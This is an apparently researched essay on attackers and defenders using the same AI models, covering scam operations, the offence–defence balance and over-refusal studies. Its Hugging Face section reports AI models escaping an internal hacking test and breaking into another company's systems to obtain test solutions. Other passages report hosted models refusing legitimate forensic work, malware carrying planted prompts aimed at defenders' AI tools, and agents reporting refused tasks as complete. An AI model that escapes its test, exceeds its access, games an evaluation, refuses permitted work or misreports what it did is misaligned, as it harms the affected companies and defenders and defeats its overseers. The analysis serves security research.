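# When attackers and defenders use the same AI models

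## What it means for attackers and defenders to share a model

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. Claude, GPT and Gemini are the best known. Because one such model can write, translate, program and analyse, people with opposed aims use the same one: hackers and the security teams that try to keep them out, scammers and banks, spammers and the platforms that filter their posts. There is a good deal of research on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, but much less on whether it matters that the two sides use the same AI.

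Criminals, their targets and banks all use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), criminal groups probably working from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used it mostly for routine tasks, such as translating messages, writing to victims and producing text for the websites of fake investment firms. One group translated a WhatsApp conversation among half a dozen invented investors from Chinese in a single block, then staged it. People who received scam messages also asked ChatGPT whether they were genuine, and for every operation the report describes, OpenAI saw the model correctly identify the fraud for at least one person. CommBank (2025), one of Australia's largest banks, announced that its staff would get ChatGPT Enterprise and that its engineers would work with OpenAI's on detecting scams and fraud.

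Suppose a fraudster and a bank analyst each ask the model to translate the same Chinese chat about an investment into natural English. Nothing in the two requests shows which one came from the fraudster. The fraudster wants to send the translation, while the analyst got the chat from a customer who lost money and needs the translation for the case file.

### Models, providers and safeguards

What a model's provider, the company that trains it and sells access to it, can do about the fraudster depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can see the exchange, decline the request or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and all that a user needs to run the model. Anyone who has them can alter the model and use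 it out of the provider's sight.

Providers give their models safeguards, which are training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. A refusal can be partial. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how the company, which had trained earlier models either to comply in full or to decline, trained GPT-5 to give as much help as the safety rules allow. The training penalised answers that broke the rules and rewarded safe answers according to how useful they were. The change was aimed at dual-use requests, which an attacker and a defender could both make in the same words.

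Security work is full of such requests. Red teaming, for example, is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and a red team does much of what a criminal would do, but reports the weaknesses instead of stealing data. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, explains why simple rules work badly here. A user's stated purpose is weak evidence because a malicious user can hide the real one, and banning whole topics blocks requests that defenders badly need. Irregular proposes that providers judge the technical content instead. They would weigh how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow and how much expertise it would supply against the benefit to a defender and how often honest users make such requests. Another approach is verified access, in which a provider loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose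 it has checked.

### Two separate questions

Most writing on AI and security is about the offence–defence balance, which compares the resources attackers need to succeed with those defenders need to stop them. If an attack that once took a skilled person a month now takes an afternoon, the balance has moved towards offence, unless defence has become easier by as much. Whether the two sides use the same model makes no difference to this comparison.

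The effect of sharing is the difference between the actual world and an imaginary one where AI is just as capable overall, but attackers and defenders use separate, unrelated models. Fluent phishing emails would exist in both worlds, so they are an effect of AI in general. Sharing can also give a fraudster the advantage of testing a message on the same model that screens a bank's mail.

Nobody can observe the imaginary world, so the evidence has to come from substitutes such as experiments that swap one model for another. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten models searched for 95 publicly known software flaws that AI had found before. Repeated scans by one model found fewer flaws than the same number of scans spread over several models, because the models' blind spots only partly overlapped. This suggests that an attacker and a defender who use the same model will find more of the same flaws than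 a pair who use different ones. They won't find identical sets, though, because results vary between scans by the same model. Four scans by a single model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one scan.

### What AI does to the balance in general

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides invest more at the same time. They started from the idea that the balance need not be a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defence that cost $1 million, $6 million will not necessarily beat a $2 million defence. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because invaders can go round it, but twice the money buys a wall along the whole border.

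They apply the idea to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each searching at random and independently of the other. Any flaw that the defender finds is useless to the attacker. The chance that the defender has missed a given flaw is (N − D)/N, so the number of zero days the attacker can expect is

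A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side's effort exceeds the number of flaws. Take a system with ten flaws and two sides of equal strength. If each finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero days. If each finds five, the figure is 2.5. At eight each it is back to 1.6, and at ten each it is zero. Early on, the two searchers seldom hit upon the same flaws, so more effort on both sides hands the attacker more openings; later the defender has found nearly everything and few openings remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better discovery tools as equivalent to more effort, which means that AI could favour first offence and then defence without any change in who has it. The simple version assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. In real software they appear all the time, and defenders come out ahead in the long run only if they can find most flaws faster than programmers add them.

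Much of the later literature can be read as a dispute about where the world now stands on this curve. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) predicted that attackers would gain more in the short term. It found that AI-assisted attacks on people, such as phishing and deepfakes, were already common, but most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that AI could give attackers a decisive advantage unless governments intervened. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. In the live hacking contests it analyses, attacking had no significant advantage over defending when defenders' scores depended on keeping their services running.

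Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that there is one answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders. He collected nine standard arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and considered how AI would affect each. For example, defenders benefit from being able to observe their own networks but are constrained by having to keep them working reliably. He identified 44 expected effects on the balance and on cyber conflict more broadly, and they do not all favor the same side. How to measure the balance is also open to dispute, since one could count money spent, damage done, the power to threaten, or daily inconveniences such as having to remember many passwords.

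The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to benefit first, because AI can help them find flaws, write code to exploit them and deceive employees in fewer and faster steps. Defenders' work is harder to speed up when it involves checking alerts, coordinating teams and repairing live systems without breaking them. Over a longer period, the National Academies see a possible advantage for defenders, who can give AI a continuous view of their own infrastructure that an outsider would struggle to match.

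The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, is more reserved. The summary of GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, describes stronger attacks and stronger defences but does not judge which side gains more. It also shows that the 2025 finding about software attacks is dated, because it lists attacks in which AI carries out several stages with little human input as an emerging trend. Both bodies report that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in attack or defence. The forecast of a short-term advantage for attackers therefore rests on expert judgement about which kinds of work AI speeds up. That judgement is plausible, but it would be much the same if attackers and defenders had separate models.

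### Four ways in which sharing can matter

Sharing a model can affect attackers and defenders in four ways: both sides gain the same capability, defenders come to share weaknesses, the provider can refuse to serve either side, and the provider can monitor both.

When attackers and defenders share a model, neither side has a better one, which helps whichever side would otherwise have been behind. Often that will be the small criminal. GAO describes an attacker with little skill who in February 2026 used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Such a person could hardly have built a model. A small hospital couldn't have either, but it can now rent one as good as the attacker's, though it may not be able to do much with it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about what it calls trailing-edge organisations,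 which depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to follow best practice. A model that finds flaws is of limited use to a firm with nobody to fix them. A well-staffed defender is better placed, since it can show the model source code and network records that the attacker lacks.

When many organisations rely on the same model, or on models so alike that they fail together, they form a model monoculture. This is dangerous for two reasons. The models can have correlated errors, meaning they make mistakes on the same inputs more often than chance would produce. Attacks can also transfer, because an input that fools one model tends to fool others. If a popular model mistakes a scam message for a harmless one, the message may get past every bank whose filter depends on that model. An attacker with access to the same model can also search for such messages in private, before any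 bank can notice.

In the search for software flaws, correlation can instead help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender gains when the two sides' discoveries overlap more. In the example with ten flaws, two independent searchers who find five each leave the attacker with 2.5 zero days on average, but if both always find the same five, the attacker has none. A flaw that the shared model cannot detect then stays hidden from both sides, at least until an attacker uses a different model or a talented human. The defender benefits only if it repairs the flaws it finds. If repair takes months, overlap means that the attacker knows which flaws are still open. The National Academies consider repair among the hardest tasks to speed up.

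**The power to refuse.** Attackers who use a shared hosted model face the provider's safeguards, which they would have no reason to build into a model of their own. This helps defenders, but the same safeguards can also block defensive work. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, hosted models refused forensic requests. A model that only defenders used would not need to refuse them. The net effect depends on who can switch models more easily. An attacker can switch to an open-weight model the same day, while a bank may have to get through contracts and approval procedures first.

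Providers can also give defenders a head start by releasing a new model to them first, so that for a time they have a capability that attackers lack. Guo and colleagues recommend this kind of early access. The National Academies expect that limits on access can give defenders time but will not last, because open-weight models and other routes spread the same abilities around the world.

When attackers and defenders use the same model, its provider can see both kinds of use. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. Its report *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* puts these checks at about 15 million messages a month. Neither a bank nor a criminal could make this comparison. But it is a poor measure of who gains, because one script can reach thousands of people while one check may protect a single reader, and because OpenAI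 can count only the scammers it recognises. The comparison's practical value depends on how the provider acts on what it sees, for example by closing accounts and warning other companies.

Each provider also has only a partial view. Victims, payments and most of the messages are on other companies' systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the investigation of a Cambodia-based group began with a lead from WhatsApp. An attacker who spreads the work over several services, as the one in GAO's February case did, may show each provider only a fragment of it. Defenders may reveal more than they would like, because their requests can contain code with unfixed flaws or a bank's rules for flagging fraud. A thief who gained access to a provider's records could learn where many of its customers are weak.

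## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models and datasets. An agent is a model that runs commands and chooses its next step without waiting for a person. The company's security staff tried to use hosted models to work out what the agent had done, but the models refused much of the work. Critics of safeguards have cited the case as proof that safeguards hold back defenders but not attackers.

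### From the break-in to the investigation

The agent got in through the system that processes datasets. It collected credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary of Hugging Face's timeline. The company recovered about 17,600 actions by the agent, made between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, which had escaped an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The only customer content the models reached was five datasets that seemed to be related to such tests.

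Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from everyday noise in security records. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company discovered the break-in by connecting several of these signs. Staff closed the entry route, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. While stopping the attack, they also recovered logs from an outside machine that the agent had used as its base.

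The logs were hard to interpret. Most of the agent's actions had failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, and many of its commands were encrypted. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), says in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that scattered code from the test also looked just like rootkits, the tools that intruders use to stay hidden. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

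The team therefore used its own AI agents to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the order of events, extracted the technical traces of the break-in, listed the credentials that the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

### What the hosted models refused

The team had first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. These contained large volumes of real attack commands, code for exploiting flaws, and traces of the channel through which the attacker controlled the machines it had taken over. Hugging Face did not name the models in its first disclosure. Forlini learned that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable from the company's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. The two models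 "refused a large part of that work", which suggests that they did some of it. The newsletter Platformer says Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's models either, but Forlini mentions only Anthropic's.

These requests were dual-use because an intruder whose code had failed could submit the same log and ask what went wrong. A chronology of logged commands would help an attacker very little, but deciphering hidden attack code could give them working code. Irregular proposes weighing what an answer would let someone do. Under that approach, a model could have drawn up the chronology and been more careful with the code.

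The refusals were probably by design. SC Media reports that Anthropic had released Fable with strict safeguards against cybersecurity tasks. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had required American models to have limited cyber capabilities before they could be released.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Fortune (2026), citing Business Insider, describes the model as on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The team used it to decipher most of the encrypted commands.

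### The asymmetry problem

In its disclosure, Hugging Face called this "the asymmetry problem" because the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", while safeguards blocked the company's own forensic work. The disclosure came five days before OpenAI came forward, and Hugging Face then supposed that the attacker had either bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none. It advised other defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they could run themselves. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was giving the providers feedback.

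Others drew broader lessons from the intrusion. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, writes of a "safety penalty" that affects defenders whenever a model refuses legitimate work but does not affect attackers. The investor David Sacks, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), argued against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models already perform. The chipmaker Nvidia brought together more than 40 organisations in an Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open security tools, although Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort.

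OpenAI's disclosure weakens the claim about the attacker. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do. One of them was a research prototype that it never meant to release. A criminal with a paid account for GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models, would have faced safeguards missing from the test. The incident therefore provides no evidence that safeguards fail to restrain criminals. If anything, it gives providers a reason to keep them, because it shows how much damage such models can do without them.

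Cisco Talos has a better argument, which does not depend on this incident. Attackers can choose models that refuse less than American hosted models do, such as the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If these are nearly as good at hacking, a hosted model's refusals do little to hinder criminals. Talos believes open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but it offers no measurements of how good they are at hacking.

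The complaint that the models refused to help a defender is valid whoever the attacker was, because Hugging Face had a legitimate purpose. Sacks's argument is also persuasive for log analysis, because anyone could download GLM-5.2, so Opus's refusal didn't stop criminals from getting the same help. The argument is weaker as a general rule. A Chinese model may be able to do a task, such as writing attack code, that a stronger American model would do much better, and the American model's refusal would then still deny the attacker the better help.

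Verified access might have spared Hugging Face the trouble. OpenAI already had such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic restricted its most capable models for security work through Project Glasswing. Hugging Face was evidently not in OpenAI's programme during the attack, because OpenAI lists admitting it among the steps it took afterwards. Membership would not have changed how Anthropic's models responded, and Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no special access to them. Lee, writing for SANS, would not rely on such arrangements during an emergency and argues that the fallback should be a tested model.

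### Whether the refusals cost time

Cisco Talos states that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but it does not say by how much or how it knows. The dates make a long delay unlikely. The team recovered the agent's logs while stopping the attack, and the agent's last action came after the team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By 16 July, Hugging Face was already describing what the analysis had found. The failed requests, the change of model and the analysis probably all happened within about three days.

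Accounts differ on whether the attack was over when the team changed models. Lee places the switch in the middle of the incident. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as part of a review after containment. The two accounts may differ only on when an incident ends, since clean-up continues after the intruder has gone.

The order of events matters because one result of the analysis was a list of the credentials the agent had touched. A stolen credential works until its owner revokes it, so a delay of even a few hours could have left some usable for longer. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI reports that this happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging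 Face had already revoked them.

The refusals certainly changed which tool the defenders used and must have delayed them somewhat, but there is no sign that they kept the attacker inside for longer. Slow detection is a more likely reason for the length of the intrusion. The agent was active from Thursday to Monday, and Lee notes that each of its exploratory probes was too minor to trigger an escalation. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

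### Keeping the evidence on the company's own machines

Local analysis also helped Hugging Face by keeping the attack data, and the credentials in it, on the company's systems. The attacker already had those credentials, but sending them to a provider would have created another copy for someone to steal, possibly before Hugging Face had revoked them all. Some attack data had presumably left before the switch to local analysis, because a hosted model can refuse a request only after the provider receives it. Hugging Face does not say whether it had removed the credentials from those first requests.

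Running GLM-5.2 takes a lot of hardware. The model has about 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, they need roughly 744 gigabytes of memory on graphics chips, according to Yotta Labs (2026), which sells access to suitable machines. They fit comfortably on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. A compressed version with half a byte per parameter needs about 372 gigabytes and fits on four of these chips, with a small loss of quality.

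Cisco Talos warns that buying the chips can take months, and most security teams have nobody who knows how to run a large model on them. Hugging Face could switch in the middle of an emergency because its business is hosting open-weight models, which also gives it a commercial interest in recommending them. Four days after the disclosure, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide by Hugging Face staff to self-hosting an open model, urged every corporate security team to act on the lesson.

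Talos suggests several cheaper arrangements. A company can rent dedicated machines and run a model of its choice on them, although these machines are often scarce. It can keep using a hosted model and have software pass any refused request to a smaller model under its own control. Firms in the same industry could also pay for a model together, but they would have to agree on rules for its use, and they would all compete for it during an attack on the whole industry. All three arrangements can avoid refusals, but they do less to protect the evidence. Rented and jointly owned machines put the data outside the company again, and trying a hosted model first means sending the data to its provider before any refusal occurs.

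### How far the two sides shared a model

The attacker and the defender in this case used different models. OpenAI's models carried out the attack, Anthropic's refused to help the defender, and Z.ai's did the analysis. The refusals show what can happen to a defender who depends on a hosted model, but they would have been just as inconvenient if defenders could not buy the attacker's models, and some of those models were in fact not for sale.

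The defenders also had a weaker model than the attacker. OpenAI describes its prototype as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, while GLM-5.2 was compared with the older GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was good enough because reading an attacker's log is a different job from breaking in, and because the team had recovered the log. Hugging Face does not name the model that sorted its alerts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it shared blind spots with the attacker's models.

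OpenAI ran the attacking models itself, so it was well placed to see what they were doing, and its security team noticed unusual activity. But according to Willison's chronology, OpenAI did not know that its own models were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure, and it made the connection only during the exchange about credentials on 20 July, a week after the agent's last action. Anthropic had received requests from Hugging Face but had no records of the attacker to compare them with. Once Hugging Face had moved the analysis to its own machines, no provider could see it.

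## How often models refuse legitimate defenders

Hugging Face's trouble with hosted models in July 2026 was one company's experience, but researchers had already begun to measure how often models refuse defenders in general. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of security tests for language models, introduced a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines, but its test requests were artificial. In March 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published what its researchers believe is the first study of requests from real defenders at work.

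### The Scale AI study

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each request was a single question with a single response. The responses came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers counted every refusal as a mistake because everyone asking was an authorised defender.

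| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
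| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

A program found the refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I'm unable to", for references to guidelines, and for warnings about misuse. The 12.2% combines flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too vague to use. One of the search patterns was "potentially malicious", which a model might well write about a suspicious file while giving the student all the help they wanted. The rate for malware analysis is therefore probably too high.

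Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, whereas the program had flagged 50%. They concluded that the published rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't quite follow. The program flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample must have contained far more flagged answers than a random draw would. The two sets of labels agreed on 80% of the answers, which means that the program wrongly flagged 35 and missed 5. If half the sample came from flagged answers and half from the rest, and the same error rates hold throughout, the true number of refusals in the full set is about 294, close to the program's count of 291. The overall rate may therefore be about right, but the program often flagged the wrong answers, so the breakdowns are less reliable than the total.

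The attack vocabulary consisted of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Campbell and colleagues describe the requests without these words as equivalent in meaning, but the percentages fit a simple split of all 2,390 requests by whether they contained any of the words, and only about 120 did. Students who wrote "payload" may also have been asking for riskier things. A further test suggests that the words alone did not determine refusals. A statistical model given only the attack vocabulary and the claims of authorisation predicted refusals hardly better than chance, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model given a numerical representation of each request's whole meaning scored 0.83.

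Oddly, models refused more often when students said they were authorised, for example by mentioning the blue team (the defending side). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. When the researchers removed the claims from refused requests and asked again, the refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of this fall may be chance, because a model's answers vary between attempts and the researchers don't report resending the requests with their original wording. Models also refused 50% of requests that had both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these.

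All three models date from 2024, so the refusal rates are out of date. The study also included no attackers, so it can't show whether a model that refuses a fifth of defenders would stop nearly every attacker or hardly any. Nor does it show how much the refusals hindered defenders. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its contest score, but they report no result.

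A provider might also reasonably decline some of the requests if a stranger made them. One student wanted a tool for training that would try default passwords on every web application in a network. The student was entitled to ask, but the model could not verify that.

### Measurements on newer models

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models in November on both safe and risky requests. Each model was given three tasks for each of 430 software flaws: find and explain the flaw in the source code, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit that used the flaw to break in. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a working attack. The researchers counted all 430 explanations and the 157 proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, which made 587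 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

Five of the seven hosted models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% (GPT-6 Astra) and 62% (Claude Opus 5.5) of the safe ones. Each of the three open-weight models refused at most 10 of 1,290 requests. These models completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check automatically.

The high refusal rates depend heavily on which requests count as risky. The five cautious models refused every request for a proof of concept, however harmless. If all of those requests count as risky, GPT-6 Astra wrongly refused only 5 of 430 requests, or about 1%, but Opus 5.5 still refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. Two experts gave the same risk rating only about half the time, although they agreed on whether a request was safe or risky in 82% of comparisons.

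The milder proofs of concept can reasonably count as defensive work. In *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A suspected flaw may turn out to be unreachable or to depend on a rare configuration. Defenders also need the proof of concept afterwards to check that a repair works.

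The two hosted models that complied with some risky requests distinguished poorly between risky and safe ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 76% of the higher-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk ones and 13% of the higher-risk ones.

The provider's filters, not the model itself, produced 99.5% of the refusals by hosted models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 similarly reports that, without its production filters, the model refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects that Anthropic tried, though that test covered many subjects besides security. Campbell and colleagues studied what models wrote in their answers, so their findings about wording may not apply to today's filters. One of those findings still partly holds. When Saebo and colleagues added a legitimate purpose to requests for five models,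 three behaved much as before, but Opus 5.5 complied with 37% to 51% of safe requests, down from 53%.

When these filters refuse a defender's request, a weaker model may still answer it. Saebo and colleagues counted handoffs from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5 as refusals. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8 on most of its interfaces, and Opus 4.8 answers unless its own filters also block the request.

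Other tests give very different rates. The security company Endor Labs gave Fable 5 a set of 200 security-related coding tasks and met no refusals. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that around 5% of a typical user's queries set off the model's safeguards. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offensive task in one test and none in another. A refusal rate therefore means little without a description of the tasks. The rise from 12.2% in Scale's study to 28% or more in *CyberDualEval* is not a trend, because students defending a network and researchers demonstrating flaws ask for different things. Saebo and colleagues also ran each task only once per model.

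Providers know that they block legitimate work, and to some extent they intend to. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says it blocks a "safety margin" of harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware analysis as benign uses that its filters are not meant to block, yet Hugging Face was refused when it tried such work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks considerably less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. OpenAI warned in September that Astra's safeguards "may occasionally flag legitimate activity as potential cyber misuse", in a post that Kelly quotes on the blog of the software company Waxell.

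It is hard to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

### Why even a good filter blocks mostly defenders

Better filters would help, but defenders far outnumber attackers among a provider's customers, so even a filter that catches most attackers can block more requests from defenders than from attackers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider receives 10,000 dual-use requests, 1% of them from attackers, and its filter blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 20% of the defenders'. The filter would block 95 requests from attackers and 1,980 from defenders.

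| | Requests | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Defenders | 9,900 | 1,980 | 7,920 |

The filter blocks 95 of the attackers' 100 requests. But it blocks 2,075 requests in all, and about 95% of those come from defenders. Even if it blocked only 2% of defenders' requests, defenders would still account for two thirds of the blocked requests. Attackers would account for most of them only if that rate fell below 1%.

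That most blocked users are defenders does not make the filter a bad one. An attack can do far more damage than a refusal. The provider should use the filter if the harm it prevents is greater than the value of the help it denies:

attackers' requests blocked × share of them that the block really stops × average harm per request > defenders' requests blocked × average loss per refusal

Suppose each refusal costs a defender $100 in extra work, so the 1,980 refusals cost $198,000. When every blocked attacker gives up, the filter is worth having if the average attacker's request would have led to more than about $2,080 of damage. If half of the attackers get the same help from another model, this threshold doubles to about $4,170, and if 80% do, it rises to about $10,420. If all of them do, the filter prevents no damage and still costs defenders $198,000. But if half of the defenders can get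 equally good help elsewhere at no cost, the average loss per refusal falls to $50 and the thresholds halve.

The share of attackers who give up can be a misleading measure of how much harm a filter prevents, because those who switch to another model may be the ones who would do the most damage. A small fraction of attacks does a disproportionate share of the harm, as Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, the paper behind Irregular's proposal to judge requests by their technical content. Suppose that 90 of the 95 blocked requests come from novices who would each do $1,000 of damage, and five come from experts who would each do $100,000. If all of them give up, the filter prevents $590,000 of damage at a cost of $198,000. If only the five experts switch to another model, the filter prevents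 $90,000 of damage, which is less than its cost, even though 90 of the 95 attackers have given up.

A provider can do better by applying the rule separately to each kind of request. For log analysis, which helps attackers little, even a low rate of mistaken refusals may be too high. A working exploit for a widely used program could do enough damage to justify refusing many honest users. Linder and colleagues do not set a threshold, because different organisations will accept different amounts of risk. They note that an attacker may gain little from an answer that a web search would also provide.

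Anthropic similarly takes other models into account. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and in principle allows it to find the rest. The right policy can therefore change once rival models catch up, even if Fable 5 stays the same.

### Whether refusals burden defenders more than attackers

Campbell and colleagues argue that safeguards can end up helping attackers, and Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, the Cisco Talos article that popularised the complaint after the Hugging Face intrusion, makes much the same case. The argument has four premises:

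1. Defenders have to ask for things that resemble attacks.
2. Hosted models refuse many of these requests.
3. Attackers can use models that rarely refuse.
4. Defenders cannot change models as easily.

If all four are true, safeguards slow defence down more than attack.

Few people dispute that defenders' requests resemble attacks. There is good evidence that hosted models refuse many of defenders' requests for proofs of concept and exploits, but much less that they refuse many requests for everyday work such as secure coding. Bianco's evidence for the refusals comes from the Scale study, which tested models from 2024. *CyberDualEval* is better evidence for current models, though it also covers only one part of a defender's job.

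The results for open-weight models support the claim that attackers can avoid refusals. Saebo and colleagues reached these models through an online service, so an attacker would not need to own the hardware. Bianco adds that state-sponsored groups moved to models they ran themselves after providers banned them. A common and reasonable reply is that blocking still slows unskilled attackers, who have to learn that other models exist, choose one and connect it to the right tools. Some will give up. This argument becomes weaker as open-weight models become easier to use, and it does not apply to experts. The benefit of switching also depends on how capable the other model is. Saebo and colleagues tested the models on known flaws and isolated targets, conditions very different from those in a defended company.

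Defenders have alternatives to a model that refuses them, and assuming otherwise is the argument's weakest premise. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security firm Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his colleagues use hosted models mainly for taking programs apart, and look for flaws and write exploits on local systems. They do this partly for secrecy, since an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Defenders can also apply for verified access, although Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block some permitted work. And they still have all the tools they used before, including older models. thezvi argues that the realistic alternative to Fable with overcautious filters was having only Opus, not having Fable without those filters. By that standard, a defender whose request falls back to Opus is no worse off than if Fable had not been released.

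Still, alternatives take time to arrange, and this favours attackers because they choose when to strike. An attacker can spend weeks finding a model that won't refuse, while a defender may first discover that a model refuses in the middle of an intrusion. Bianco points out that each refusal then sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies hand defence over to AI agents, because an agent may not try again after a refusal and may even report the task as complete. Markovic (2026) reports in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that some attackers already put text in their malware that is meant to make a defender's AI tool refuse to analyse it.

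Hugging Face recommended having a tested fallback model, and Bianco also advises teams to record how often their models refuse. Teams with a tested fallback lose little time to a refusal, so the argument largely fails for them. It is strongest for organisations that have one hosted model and nobody with the time to set up another. Chris Thompson, who heads the security firm RemoteThreat, sees a further problem even for those that can switch, because the policy pushes law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models.

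Campbell et al. and Saebo et al. measured how often models refuse, but not how long a refused attacker or defender takes to get the same help elsewhere. Their results therefore do not show how large the attackers' advantage is.

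## Project Glasswing and the head start for defenders

Safeguards work one request at a time, but a provider can also keep a whole model from the public and let chosen defenders use it first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 through Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them.

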